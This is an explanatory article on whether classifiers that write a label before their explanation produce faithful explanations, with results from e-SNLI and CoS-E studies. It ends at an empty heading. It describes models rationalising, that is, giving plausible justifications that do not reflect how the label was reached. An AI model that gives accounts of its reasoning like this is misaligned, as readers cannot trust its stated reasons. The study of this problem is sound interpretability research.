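# Generating an explanation after a predicted label: consistency and rationalisation

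## Labels, explanations and the order in which a model writes them

A text classifier reads text and outputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Researchers also train classifiers to write an explanation, a sentence or two offered as the reason for the label. A language model writes from left to right, so one of the two outputs must come first. In label-first generation, the model picks a label and then writes the explanation with that label as a prefix. In explanation-first generation, the model writes the explanation before the label. A label prefix can influence every word of the explanation, so we can expect the explanation to fit the label. That fit doesn't show that the explanation reports why the model picked the label, because the label was fixed before the explanation began.

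### Two tasks with written explanations

Much of the research uses two tasks. In the first, natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether one (the premise) makes the other (the hypothesis) true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the SNLI dataset by showing crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asking for three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples in the instructions included "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false). This produced 570,152 pairs. Four more workers then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth, and any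 label that at least three of the five people chose became the gold label, the one the dataset treats as correct. All five agreed on only 58% of the sample, so some gold labels reflect only a majority.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to the SNLI dataset. One item has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and the label contradiction. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

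The annotators saw the gold label before they wrote their explanations. They first highlighted the words that mattered, following rules that depended on the label. Entailment required at least one word of the premise, contradiction required words in both sentences, and neutral allowed words in the hypothesis only. The annotators then had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words in the explanation. Most of the explanations were sound, but Camburu and colleagues report a final error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

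The other task is commonsense question answering, in which a model picks an answer from a short list. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a collection of human explanations for an existing set of such questions. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The gold answer is "have fun", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Here too the annotators knew the gold answer. They were asked why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, although no model had predicted anything. CoS-E is far smaller than e-SNLI. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five.

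A label used as a prefix gives the decoder more content to work with in CoS-E than in e-SNLI. The e-SNLI prefix is always one of the same three words, none of which describes the subject of the example. The CoS-E answer changes from question to question and can supply part of the explanation, as when a decoder starts from "have fun" and continues with a sentence about having fun.

Both datasets share a limitation as training material. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 such datasets, describes explanations of this sort as answers to why an input has a certain label, and the datasets as human justifications for the true label. An annotator who explains the hamburger question is thinking about hamburgers and friends, not about a model. A model that learns to imitate these explanations learns how people justify an answer they were given.

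### One token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the trained systems are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder writes the output from them. T5, which recurs in this research, is an encoder-decoder. Models of the GPT type have only a decoder, and treat the input as the opening of a text to continue. In both types, the decoder is autoregressive. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the network computes a probability for every possible next token given everything so far, and the system picks one, appends it, and runs the network again.

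Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $e_1, \dots, e_T$ for the tokens of the explanation. With the label in front, the probability of the whole explanation is

$$p(e \mid x, y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(e_t \mid x, y, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}).$$

Formally, a label prefix only adds the label $y$ to the conditions in every factor of the product. How the label reaches later tokens depends on the network. An LSTM, the older design, keeps a running state that each new word updates, so the label affects later words only through what the state retains of it. A Transformer can attend directly to the label's position, however many words have come since. The formula allows either network to make little use of $y$, and training determines how much the label affects the explanation.

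During training, the model receives the human-written (gold) tokens up to each position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next gold token. This is called teacher forcing. When the trained model generates, it has no gold text, so each step builds on its own earlier output. A label-first model was therefore trained to continue from gold labels but now has to continue from the predicted label. If that label is wrong, the model is continuing from a combination of input and label that did not occur in training.

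### Two factorisations of one probability

The probability that a model outputs a certain label together with a certain explanation is the joint probability $p(y, e \mid x)$. The chain rule of probability splits it in two ways:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e).$$

Label-first generation follows the first product, and explanation-first generation follows the second. The two products are equal for an exact joint distribution, so in that case the order would not matter.

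The order can change the predicted label even when a model has learned the distribution exactly. Suppose, as an invented example, that for some input the distribution gives probability 0.2 to each of three explanations that go with contradiction, and 0.4 to a single explanation that goes with neutral. The probability of a given contradiction explanation together with its label is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 if the label comes first and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the explanation does, so a system that samples at random would produce the same mix of outputs either way. But many systems take the likeliest option at each stage. If the label comes first, such a system picks contradiction, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the explanation comes first, it picks the neutral explanation, which has probability 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others, and then the label neutral.

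Learning introduces further differences between the two orders. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes each order as two sampling steps, with separate parameters for the label and the explanation. The distributions for the two steps multiply to give a joint distribution over labels and explanations, but the label-first and explanation-first joint distributions need not be the same.

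Experiments on token order suggest that a trained model won't give a text quite the same probability in every order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that every order of factorisation assigns a text the same probability if the factors come from one true distribution. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers in forward, backward and scrambled order. Forward and backward models came close, with a correlation above 0.99 in how well they predicted individual texts, but the forward models were consistently a little better, and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that all orders are valid, but some make prediction easier than others. Order matters even for LLaDA-2.1, a model built to fill in tokens in any order. *Decoding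 in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the log-probability this model gives a text shifts by up to 0.49 nats per token with the order, a factor of about 1.6 in probability for the average token.

With labels and explanations, the gap has more specific causes, two of which Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) measured with T5 models in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*. One is the amount of usable training data, because a label-first predictor can train on every labelled example, including those without an explanation, whereas both parts of an explanation-first system need explanations. When only 10% of the e-SNLI explanations were available, label-first prediction reached 90.81% test accuracy and explanation-first prediction reached 83.87%. With all the explanations, explanation-first accuracy rose to 89.22%.

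The other cause is that an explanation-first predictor trains on human explanations but then has to work from machine-written ones. When Jang and Lukasiewicz retrained it on machine-written explanations, its accuracy on CoS-E version 1.0 rose from 55.96% to 65.13%, about the same as the label-first model's 65.05%. So on that dataset, almost all of the deficit came from this mismatch rather than from putting the explanation first.

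The algebra does not apply to some explanation-first systems, because their second model receives the explanation without the original input and so computes $p(y \mid e)$ instead of $p(y \mid x, e)$. A good explanation of the hamburger question, however, is written for a reader who has seen the question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found that leaving out the input lowered a T5 predictor's accuracy by about 5.6 points on CoS-E version 1.0 and about one point on e-SNLI, even with human-written explanations.

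Many later systems use a single model to write both the label and the explanation, and researchers call them "joint" or "self-rationalising". These terms don't specify the order in which the model writes the two. The T5 model that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained writes the answer, then the word "explanation" and a colon, then the explanation itself, so it is a label-first model.

Sharing one set of weights doesn't make the orders equivalent either. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the instructions fixed and swapped only the positions of answer and explanation in the output. The task was a version of e-SNLI with an image as the premise. On items whose gold label was contradiction, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without further training gave the same label in both orders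 only 58.1% of the time. After fine-tuning on both orders, it did so 93.5% of the time. A coherent distribution could produce some disagreement of this kind, as the invented case shows, but the size of the change suggests that much of it depended on how the model was trained.

### Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is consistent if it supports the label it accompanies rather than another label. A wrong label can still have a consistent explanation. Readers sometimes need to see the input to judge consistency. Camburu and colleagues give the example of the explanation "A woman is a person". For the premise "A woman is in the park", it supports entailment if the hypothesis is that a person is in the park, and contradiction if the hypothesis is that nobody is.

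The other two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, take their standard definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need one.

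Here is an invented example of an explanation that is consistent and plausible but not faithful. The premise is "A woman is chopping onions in a kitchen" and the hypothesis is "The woman is sleeping". The model predicts contradiction and writes, "Nobody can chop onions while asleep." The explanation supports the label, and most readers would accept it. But suppose the classifier ignores the premise and has learned only that hypotheses with the word "sleeping" tend to be contradictions. SNLI does have that pattern, and Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that received only the hypothesis still got 67% of the labels right. If the premise were changed to a woman lying in bed with her eyes closed, this classifier would still predict contradiction. A faithful explanation would have been "the hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'", which most readers would find absurd as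 a reason.

Training on human explanations does nothing to prevent this. The loss rewards text that resembles what an annotator wrote and contains no term for what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly say that a text generator trained this way is not guaranteed to be faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat a link between label and explanation inside the model as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and later research has devised tests that check for more than this link.

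Rationalisation means producing a justification for an answer that is already fixed, however that answer was produced. Rajani and colleagues used the word for their label-first setting, where the model's input ended with the chosen answer and the word "because", and they did not count the output as commonsense reasoning. A model that writes its explanation first may still be rationalising, since its answer may already be fixed internally before it writes anything. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue that a model that explains without receiving a label has to predict one implicitly in order to have something to explain.

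The term applies whenever a model justifies an answer that is already fixed, whether or not the justification is false. In the onion example, a better classifier could actually compare chopping with sleeping and then write the same sentence after the same label. It would still be justifying a fixed answer, but the sentence would be faithful.

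## How a label is put in front of the explanation

Label-first explanation is older than e-SNLI. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) described a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and then writes a sentence supporting that name. A typical output begins "This is a Kentucky Warbler because" and mentions a black cheek patch. Most later systems explain labels for text instead of pictures, and they differ in how they pass the label to the component that writes the explanation.

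### A species as an extra input

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, for instance that a certain filter in the network was highly active. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for instance that the bird has red eyes. They set out to produce only justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people who don't know computer vision.

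An image classifier that is right about 84% of the time across 200 species supplies a predicted species and 8,192 numbers that describe the picture. Two LSTMs then write the explanation word by word. The lower LSTM reads the previous word. The upper LSTM reads the lower one's output, the picture's features and a vector representing the predicted species, and computes a probability for every possible next word. To make the species vectors, Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM to write sentences about the pictures and averaged its internal states over the sentences for each species. Each vector therefore carries information about how people describe that species, which is much more than its name would provide.

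Ordinary training scores a sentence one word at a time, but whether a sentence fits only one species depends on the whole sentence. Neither "black" nor "red eye" singles out the Bronzed Cowbird, while a description of an all-black bird with a bright red eye does. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added what they call a discriminative loss. During training, the model writes a sentence $\tilde{w}$ of its own, and a separate classifier that sees only this sentence guesses the species. The reward is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct species $C$. Training minimises

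$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(C \mid \tilde{w})\,\right],$$

where $L_R$ is the ordinary word-by-word loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Gradients can't pass through a random choice of words, so they used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of a sampled sentence in proportion to its reward.

This reward is high for any sentence from which a reader could guess the species without the picture. A sentence can therefore get a high reward by mentioning a feature that the species usually has but this bird lacks, and only the ordinary loss discourages that. A baseline that received the species but no picture shows the risk, because it wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species. It mentioned a red spot for two Downy Woodpeckers, though only one had it. The full system mentioned the spot only for the bird that had it.

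Hendricks and colleagues measured how well a sentence fitted its species by comparing it with the human sentences for all 200 species and recording the correct species' rank. With the picture alone, the correct species ranked 24th on average. Adding the species vector improved this to about 18th, adding the discriminative loss without the vector improved it to 20th, and adding both improved it to 13th. The baseline with no picture ranked 16th, ahead of every picture-based version except the full system. So an explanation can fit its label fairly well without using the input at all.

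### The label as the decoder's first word

Camburu and colleagues applied the idea to sentence pairs in a model called PredictAndExplain. They attached a decoder to InferSent, an existing classifier for natural language inference.

A bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, processes the premise and the hypothesis separately. For each dimension of its output, the model keeps the largest value found at any word. This gives one vector of 4,096 numbers for the premise, $u$, and one for the hypothesis, $v$. The model joins them into

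$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u - v|,\; u \odot v\,],$$

where $|u - v|$ is the absolute difference in each dimension and $u \odot v$ is the product in each dimension. These two extra parts make it easier for the classifier to see where the sentences differ and where they agree. A small three-layer network reads $f$ and gives a probability to each of the three labels.

The decoder is a one-layer LSTM. Its initial state is $f$, and at every step it receives $f$ and the previous word as input. The first input word is the label as plain text ("entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral"). For example, when an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis, the decoder receives "contradiction" and should continue with something like "Holds a stick implies using hands".

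The decoder receives $f$ at every step but the label only once, so the LSTM has to carry the label forward in its state. The label is also partly redundant, because the classifier computes it from $f$ alone and the decoder could in principle do the same. Given the label word, the decoder doesn't have to repeat that computation and perhaps get a different answer. The decoder receives nothing from inside the classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a thesis that reports the same experiment, gives this as an example of why such explanations might not be faithful.

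Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is used because the explanation loss adds up over all the words, which makes it much larger than the label loss. Camburu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. The explanation term is still larger at that value. Their model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, was 10.58, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.4 per word. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted about twelve words in the average e-SNLI explanation, so the explanation loss is near 29, or 12 after weighting. A classifier that guessed evenly among three labels would have a label loss of 1.1, or 0.7 after weighting.

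Neither loss term compares the explanation with the predicted label. During training, the decoder is given the gold label, so the explanation loss does not depend on the classifier's output. The only part of the model that both losses train is the encoder that produces $u$ and $v$. If explanations agree with predictions, it is because the decoder has learned what people write after each label word.

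### Gold labels in training, predicted labels in use

Like other label-first models, PredictAndExplain trains on gold labels but generates explanations from predicted labels at test time. Its classifier mislabels roughly one pair in six.

The training loss did not determine what the decoder should do when the label word and the sentence pair disagree. The decoder might justify the label, ignore it and explain the relation it finds in $f$, or mix the two. The label will probably determine at least the opening words, because human explanations in e-SNLI have common forms for each label, such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." for neutral, and the label word makes it easy to predict which form comes next. Once the decoder has written "Just because", the rest of the sentence has to say that something does not follow. The subject matter still has to come from $f$, since the label word contains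 none.

Two errors reported by Camburu and colleagues fit this account. In one, three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral. Its explanation starts "Just because the men are in the middle of a street" and continues that this does not mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues remark that the explanation would be sound if the network had not left out the detail about the camera. In the other, firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are fighting a fire inside it. The gold label is neutral, but the model predicted contradiction. Its explanation was that the firefighters "can not be" doing two things "at the same time", a common form for contradictions.

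The bird system behaved similarly. When it mistook a Laysan Albatross for a Cactus Wren, it described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. According to Hendricks and colleagues, explanations of wrong predictions often mention features that the picture and the predicted species share. Such an explanation is consistent with the wrong label and true of the picture, so readers may struggle to spot the mistake.

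Training the decoder on predicted labels would remove the mismatch but create a worse problem. The annotator wrote each explanation for the gold label, so wherever the prediction was wrong, the decoder would learn to follow one label with an argument for another. Training on gold labels does not prepare the decoder for wrong predictions, but it does train it to write explanations that match the label in the prefix.

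### What the e-SNLI comparison can and can't tell us

Adding explanations barely reduced PredictAndExplain's label accuracy. It averaged 83.96% over five training runs, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier without a decoder, and accuracy varied by about 0.25 points between runs. The loss can be larger on other tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a T5 model lost only 0.14 points on e-SNLI when it also had to explain, but 4.32 points on CoS-E version 1.0 and 6.14 on version 1.11.

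The explanations were poor. Camburu scored the first 100 test explanations by hand but counted only the 80 where the predicted label was correct, since an explanation of a wrong label could hardly be correct. These 80 explanations were 34.68% correct, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

Camburu and colleagues compared this with an explanation-first design called ExplainThenPredict. It uses the same encoder and the same kind of decoder, but has no classifier or label prefix. A separate network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. This works on e-SNLI because the label can usually be inferred from the explanation, and the separate network reached 96.83% accuracy. They built one version with the plain decoder and one with attention, which lets the decoder use individual words of the premise and hypothesis instead of relying on $f$.

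| | PredictAndExplain | ExplainThenPredict, plain | ExplainThenPredict, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Label first | Explanation first | Explanation first |
| Label accuracy | 83.96% | 81.59% | 81.71% |
| Correct explanations where the label was right | 34.68% | 49.8% | 64.27% |
| Perplexity of explanations (lower is better) | 10.58 | 8.95 | 6.1 |
| Decoder size | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
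| Criterion for choosing the model | Label accuracy | Perplexity | Perplexity |

This table doesn't establish that a label prefix makes explanations worse, because the models also differ in other ways, shown in the lower rows. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first model for its label accuracy, and they say this should temper any judgement of its explanations. That choice led to a decoder half the size. The plain explanation-first model, which has almost the same architecture, had better perplexity with 1,024 units than with 512, so the label-first model's decoder was probably too small. The label-first model also had to share its encoder with a classifier, while the explanation-first generators trained on explanations alone.

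Adding attention, which doesn't change the order of label and explanation, accounts for the 14-point gap between the two explanation-first models. That gap is about as large as the 15-point gap between the label-first model and the explanation-first model without attention. Each percentage also has a margin of error of roughly ten points, because each model had only about 80 graded explanations.

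The percentages also cover different sets of examples, because each model's score includes only the examples it labelled correctly. In ExplainThenPredict, the label comes from the explanation, so the score excludes any explanation so garbled that it makes the second network predict the wrong label. PredictAndExplain predicts the label from $f$, so a garbled explanation still counts if the label is correct.

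To isolate the effect of the prefix, one would train the same decoder with and without it, at the same size, and choose both models by the same criterion. Camburu and colleagues did not run that comparison. The closest is in *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020), which rebuilt both orders with pretrained language models. Five annotators judged explanations for the first 100 test examples. Where the label was right, they accepted 90.44% of the label-first explanations and 92.47% of the explanation-first ones. On 100 examples from MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied kinds of text on which neither system had trained, three annotators accepted 69.08% of the label-first explanations and 47.22% of the explanation-first ones. The two systems differ in more than the order, and the annotators' yes-or-no judgements aren't comparable with Camburu's partial scores. But the label-first system did not show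 the large deficit it had in 2018, which suggests that the deficit came mostly from the decoder and the way of choosing the model.

A test of PredictAndExplain on other datasets also suggests that putting a correct label before the explanation does little to help a decoder that can't write about the material. On MultiNLI, without further training, only 1.92% of the model's explanations were correct even where the label was right, and most were nonsense or off the subject.

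### Other places for the label

Later systems mostly replaced the purpose-built decoder with a pretrained language model, which could take the label as ordinary text. The label can go in several places.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5 on inputs that begin with the word "explain", training it to write the label, then "explanation:", then the explanation. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained two T5 models, a predictor that outputs the label and an explainer that takes the label as part of its input. Rajani and colleagues placed the answer at the end of a prompt for GPT. Kumar and Talukdar trained one GPT-2 generator for each label and used no label text.

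| System | Input to the model that writes the explanation | What that model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | `explain sentiment: …` followed by a film review | `negative explanation: the acting was terrible` |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz | `explain nli Premise: … Hypothesis: … Label: entailment` | `A land rover is a vehicle` |
| Rajani and colleagues | The question, then `have fun, tasty, or indigestion? have fun because` | The explanation |
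| Kumar and Talukdar | `Premise: … Hypothesis: …` and a marker that opens the explanation | The explanation, from the generator for one label |

**Written by the model itself.** The format of Narang and colleagues needs no special architecture and no change to the loss. The training target is a single string, and its loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(e \mid x, y),$$

which is the loss of PredictAndExplain with equal weights on the two parts, apart from a constant factor. The label is just the first few tokens of the output, as in this CoS-E example from the T5 model of Wiegreffe and colleagues: "house explanation: a house is the only place that would have air conditioning."

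The mismatch between gold and predicted labels remains but is less visible because the model writes the label itself. Narang and colleagues normally took the most likely token at each step, so the label was final before the explanation began. In one experiment they used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and can still drop a label if its explanation turns out to be improbable. The explanation can therefore influence the label even though the label comes first in the text.

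Without the word "explain", the model outputs only the label, so the training mix can include examples that lack explanations. The 11-billion-parameter version trained by Narang and colleagues kept about the same accuracy with all the labels but only 100 e-SNLI explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz assume in their comparison that a joint model can't use examples without explanations, and the joint model they trained lost accuracy as explanations became scarce. The results of Narang and colleagues show that this limitation comes from the training set-up, not the format.

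With full training data, the large model reached 92.3% label accuracy on e-SNLI, and raters accepted 90% of its explanations, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. Narang and colleagues showed the raters the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. A high score therefore means people found the explanations consistent and plausible. The researchers add that the model could be making up a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its prediction.

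**In the input of a separate explainer.** In Jang and Lukasiewicz's design, the encoder reads the label together with the premise and hypothesis. T5's encoder lets every token attend to every other, so the label can change how the network represents the premise. In Narang and colleagues' format, the encoder processes the input before the label is generated, so the label affects only the decoder. Rajani and colleagues' prompt is closer to Narang's format, because a GPT model reads from left to right and processes the question before the answer.

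When the predictor and the explainer are separate models, they share no weights. The explainer receives the input and the label, but no information about how the predictor got from one to the other. It would write the same explanation if a coin toss had picked the same label. Any match between the explanation and the predictor's reasons must come from the two models having learned similar things from similar data. A single model that produces both the label and the explanation could use the same internal computations for both, although nothing in its training requires this.

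Kumar and Talukdar built the label into the generator's weights. They split the e-SNLI training data by gold label and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, with about 345 million parameters, on each part. The entailment generator's input does not include the word "entailment", because that generator was fine-tuned only on explanations of entailment. A separate classifier can pick the label, and the system then shows the explanation from the matching generator. This design avoids the risk that a single model with a label prefix learns to give the prefix little weight.

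This design also makes the training mismatch routine, because each generator has trained only on pairs with its own gold label. When all three write about the same pair, at least two are explaining a relation that doesn't hold. Kumar and Talukdar make use of this by comparing the three explanations before choosing a label. Jang and Lukasiewicz point out that the approach can't extend to CoS-E, because the answers change with every question. Wiegreffe and colleagues count 6,387 different answer options for 7,610 training questions in version 1.0, so most generators would have almost nothing to train on.

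### Which designs accept a label from outside

To find out how much the label shapes the explanation, a researcher has to change the label and keep the input the same. Most of these designs allow this. In Hendricks and colleagues' system, the researcher can substitute another species vector. In PredictAndExplain, they can give the decoder a different first word, just as the training procedure supplied the gold label. They can change the word after "Label:" for a separate explainer, or the answer before "because" in a GPT prompt. If each label has its own generator, they can run a different generator. ExplainThenPredict doesn't allow this because it generates the explanation before the label.

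Someone who controls the decoder can make a joint model of the kind Narang and colleagues trained explain a chosen label, by writing "contradiction explanation:" at the start of the output and letting the model continue. Teacher forcing supplied the label in the same way in every training example, and the model assigns probabilities to explanations after any label, including ones it would not have chosen. Jang and Lukasiewicz also count these joint models among those that can't explain a chosen label, which is true for someone who controls only the input.

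The effect of imposing a label depends on the design. A separate explainer receives only a label from the predictor, so an imposed label is the same kind of input as a real prediction. In PredictAndExplain, $f$ stays the same and still contains whatever led the classifier to its own choice. A joint model likewise keeps the internal computations that favoured its original label. If its explanation doesn't follow the imposed label, the prefix may have little influence on the decoder, or evidence for another answer elsewhere in the network may be counteracting it.

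## How far the explanation matches the label, and how much of the match is leakage

Most tests of consistency check whether a classifier can predict the label from the explanation without seeing the input. A correct prediction shows that the explanation fits the label in some way, but not whether the explanation argues for the label or only restates it.

### Reading the label back from the explanation

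Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 classifier to predict gold labels from human explanations. For e-SNLI, the classifier received only the explanation. For CoS-E, it also received the answer choices, but not the question. They then gave it explanations from two T5 generators, their label-first model and one that learned to write explanations from the input alone, without a label.

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
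|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels recovered from human explanations | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Recovered from label-first explanations | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Recovered from explanations generated without a label | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Label accuracy of the label-first model | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |

The label made little difference on e-SNLI but changed the result by about eight points on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that e-SNLI has enough training examples per label for a generator to learn to infer the label. On CoS-E the generator often can't, and an explanation for the wrong answer then misleads whatever reads it.

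However, this test compares the classifier's guess with the gold label and not with the label the model predicted. An explanation that fits a wrong prediction perfectly therefore counts as a failure. Let $A$ be the model's label accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of gold labels that the classifier recovers where the model was right, and $m$ the share it recovers where the model was wrong. The recovery rate is

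$$R = A\,c + (1 - A)\,m.$$

If every explanation reveals the predicted label, then $c = 1$ and $m = 0$, and recovery equals accuracy. The last row of the table shows that the label-first model's recovery was within three points of its accuracy on all three datasets, so its recovery rate mostly measures how often its predicted label was right.

A recovery rate close to accuracy doesn't prove that the explanations are consistent. On CoS-E version 1.0, a rate of 62% could mean that the classifier recovered 96% of the gold labels where the model was right and none where it was wrong, or about 85% and 20%. In the second case, a fair number of explanations supported the gold answer after the model had picked another one.

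There is weak evidence that label-first explanations reveal the answer more readily than human ones. On version 1.0, the classifier identifies the gold answer from human explanations 84.84% of the time. If it identified the predicted answer from the model's explanations equally often, and its errors fell evenly on the other two choices, recovery would be about 57.7%. The actual figure is 62%, and the same calculation also falls below the actual figures on the other two datasets. The evidence is weak because the questions that the model answers correctly may simply have explanations that are easier to classify.

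### The same model with and without the label

Jang and Lukasiewicz repeated the recovery test with their label-first predictor and separate explainer, their label-first joint model and an explanation-first system. They changed the procedure by training a new classifier on the generated explanations of each system, so each classifier could learn the habits of the explainer it was reading. These are their results on CoS-E version 1.11:

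| | Gold labels recovered | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first, separate explainer | 57.99% | 57.74% |
| Label-first, joint model | 52.01% | 53.43% |
| Explanation-first | 36.15% | 46.93% |

For the separate explainer, recovery is slightly higher than accuracy, which is possible only if the classifier found the gold answer in some explanations of wrong predictions. The separate explainer's six-point lead over the joint model is not clear evidence of better consistency, because its predictor was also four points more accurate. On version 1.0 and on e-SNLI, the two label-first systems were within a point of each other in recovery.

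The explanation-first figure of 36.15% is surprisingly low, given that Wiegreffe and colleagues recovered 45.45% from a similar generator on the same dataset. Version 1.11 is a poor dataset for this test because, as Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, about a fifth of its human explanations are duplicates unrelated to their questions. If a generator learns to produce such sentences, a classifier can't use them to predict the label. On the cleaner version 1.0, the explanation-first system reached 51.61% and the joint model 60.91%, a gap close to the one Wiegreffe and colleagues found.

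Jang and Lukasiewicz also found that machine-written explanations can make up for a shortage of human ones. Using only a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, they had the explanation-first generator write explanations for the whole training set and trained the second model on those. Its accuracy reached 90.16%, less than a percentage point below the label-first predictor's. Without machine-written explanations, the joint model's accuracy fell from 90.91% with all the human explanations to 87.65% with a tenth of them. However, generating the explanations took more than four hours on their hardware.

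Their experiment also includes a fairly clean test of what the label adds to the explanation. The separate explainer and the explanation-first generator are T5 models of the same size, trained with the same settings, and differ only in whether the input includes the label. Jang and Lukasiewicz compared both models' outputs with human explanations using BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with GPT-2. They fine-tuned it once on texts with the label before the explanation and once on texts with the explanation first.

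| BLEU | Label available to the explainer | No label yet |
|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 29.36 | 29.07 |
| T5, CoS-E 1.0 | 6.51 | 5.48 |
| T5, CoS-E 1.11 | 6.60 | 5.10 |
| GPT-2, e-SNLI | 26.90 | 21.70 |

With T5, the label barely changed the e-SNLI score. It helped more on CoS-E, where the answer is a phrase that often belongs in the explanation. With GPT-2, the order made a difference of more than five points on e-SNLI. The label-first GPT-2 was also more accurate (89.70% against 87.89%), but by too little to explain that difference. Jang and Lukasiewicz averaged three training runs, whereas Schuff and colleagues describe repeated runs only for their smaller models, so some of the GPT-2 difference could be chance. The two experiments don't support a general estimate of how much a label prefix improves the score.

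BLEU is also a poor measure of explanation quality. Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test pair, and the third scored 22.51 against the other two. PredictAndExplain scored 22.40, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. If a model predicts the wrong label and explains it consistently, BLEU also compares that explanation with human explanations of the gold label.

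Schuff and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings. Crowd workers rated the outputs of seven systems, along with the human explanations from e-SNLI, on 100 sentence pairs. Each system received 500 ratings on each question, including whether the explanation was correct. BLEU scores differed by up to ten points, but the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring systems did not get significantly different ratings. For explanation correctness, one ensemble was rated significantly higher than two of the smaller models, and no other differences were significant. The human explanations ranked in the lower half on every question. The study left out the explanation-first GPT-2, so it does not show whether readers would have noticed that model's five-point deficit.

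The ensembles in this study show that an explanation can be consistent with a label while having little to do with how that label was predicted. Five models voted on the label, and the label-first GPT-2 then explained the winning label, even if it had voted for a different one. Its explanations had a BLEU score of 27.10, slightly higher than when GPT-2 explained its own predictions, because the vote was right more often. A stricter ensemble, which did well in the human ratings, ignored a model's vote if the explanation-first GPT-2 predicted a different label after reading the sentence pair and that model's explanation. This filtering left accuracy at 90.24%, and on a separate test with misleading negations it lowered accuracy from 52.51% to 42.18%. Filtering can lower accuracy because a model may predict the correct label but give an explanation that doesn't match it, and the filter then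 discards the correct vote.

### How explanations give the label away

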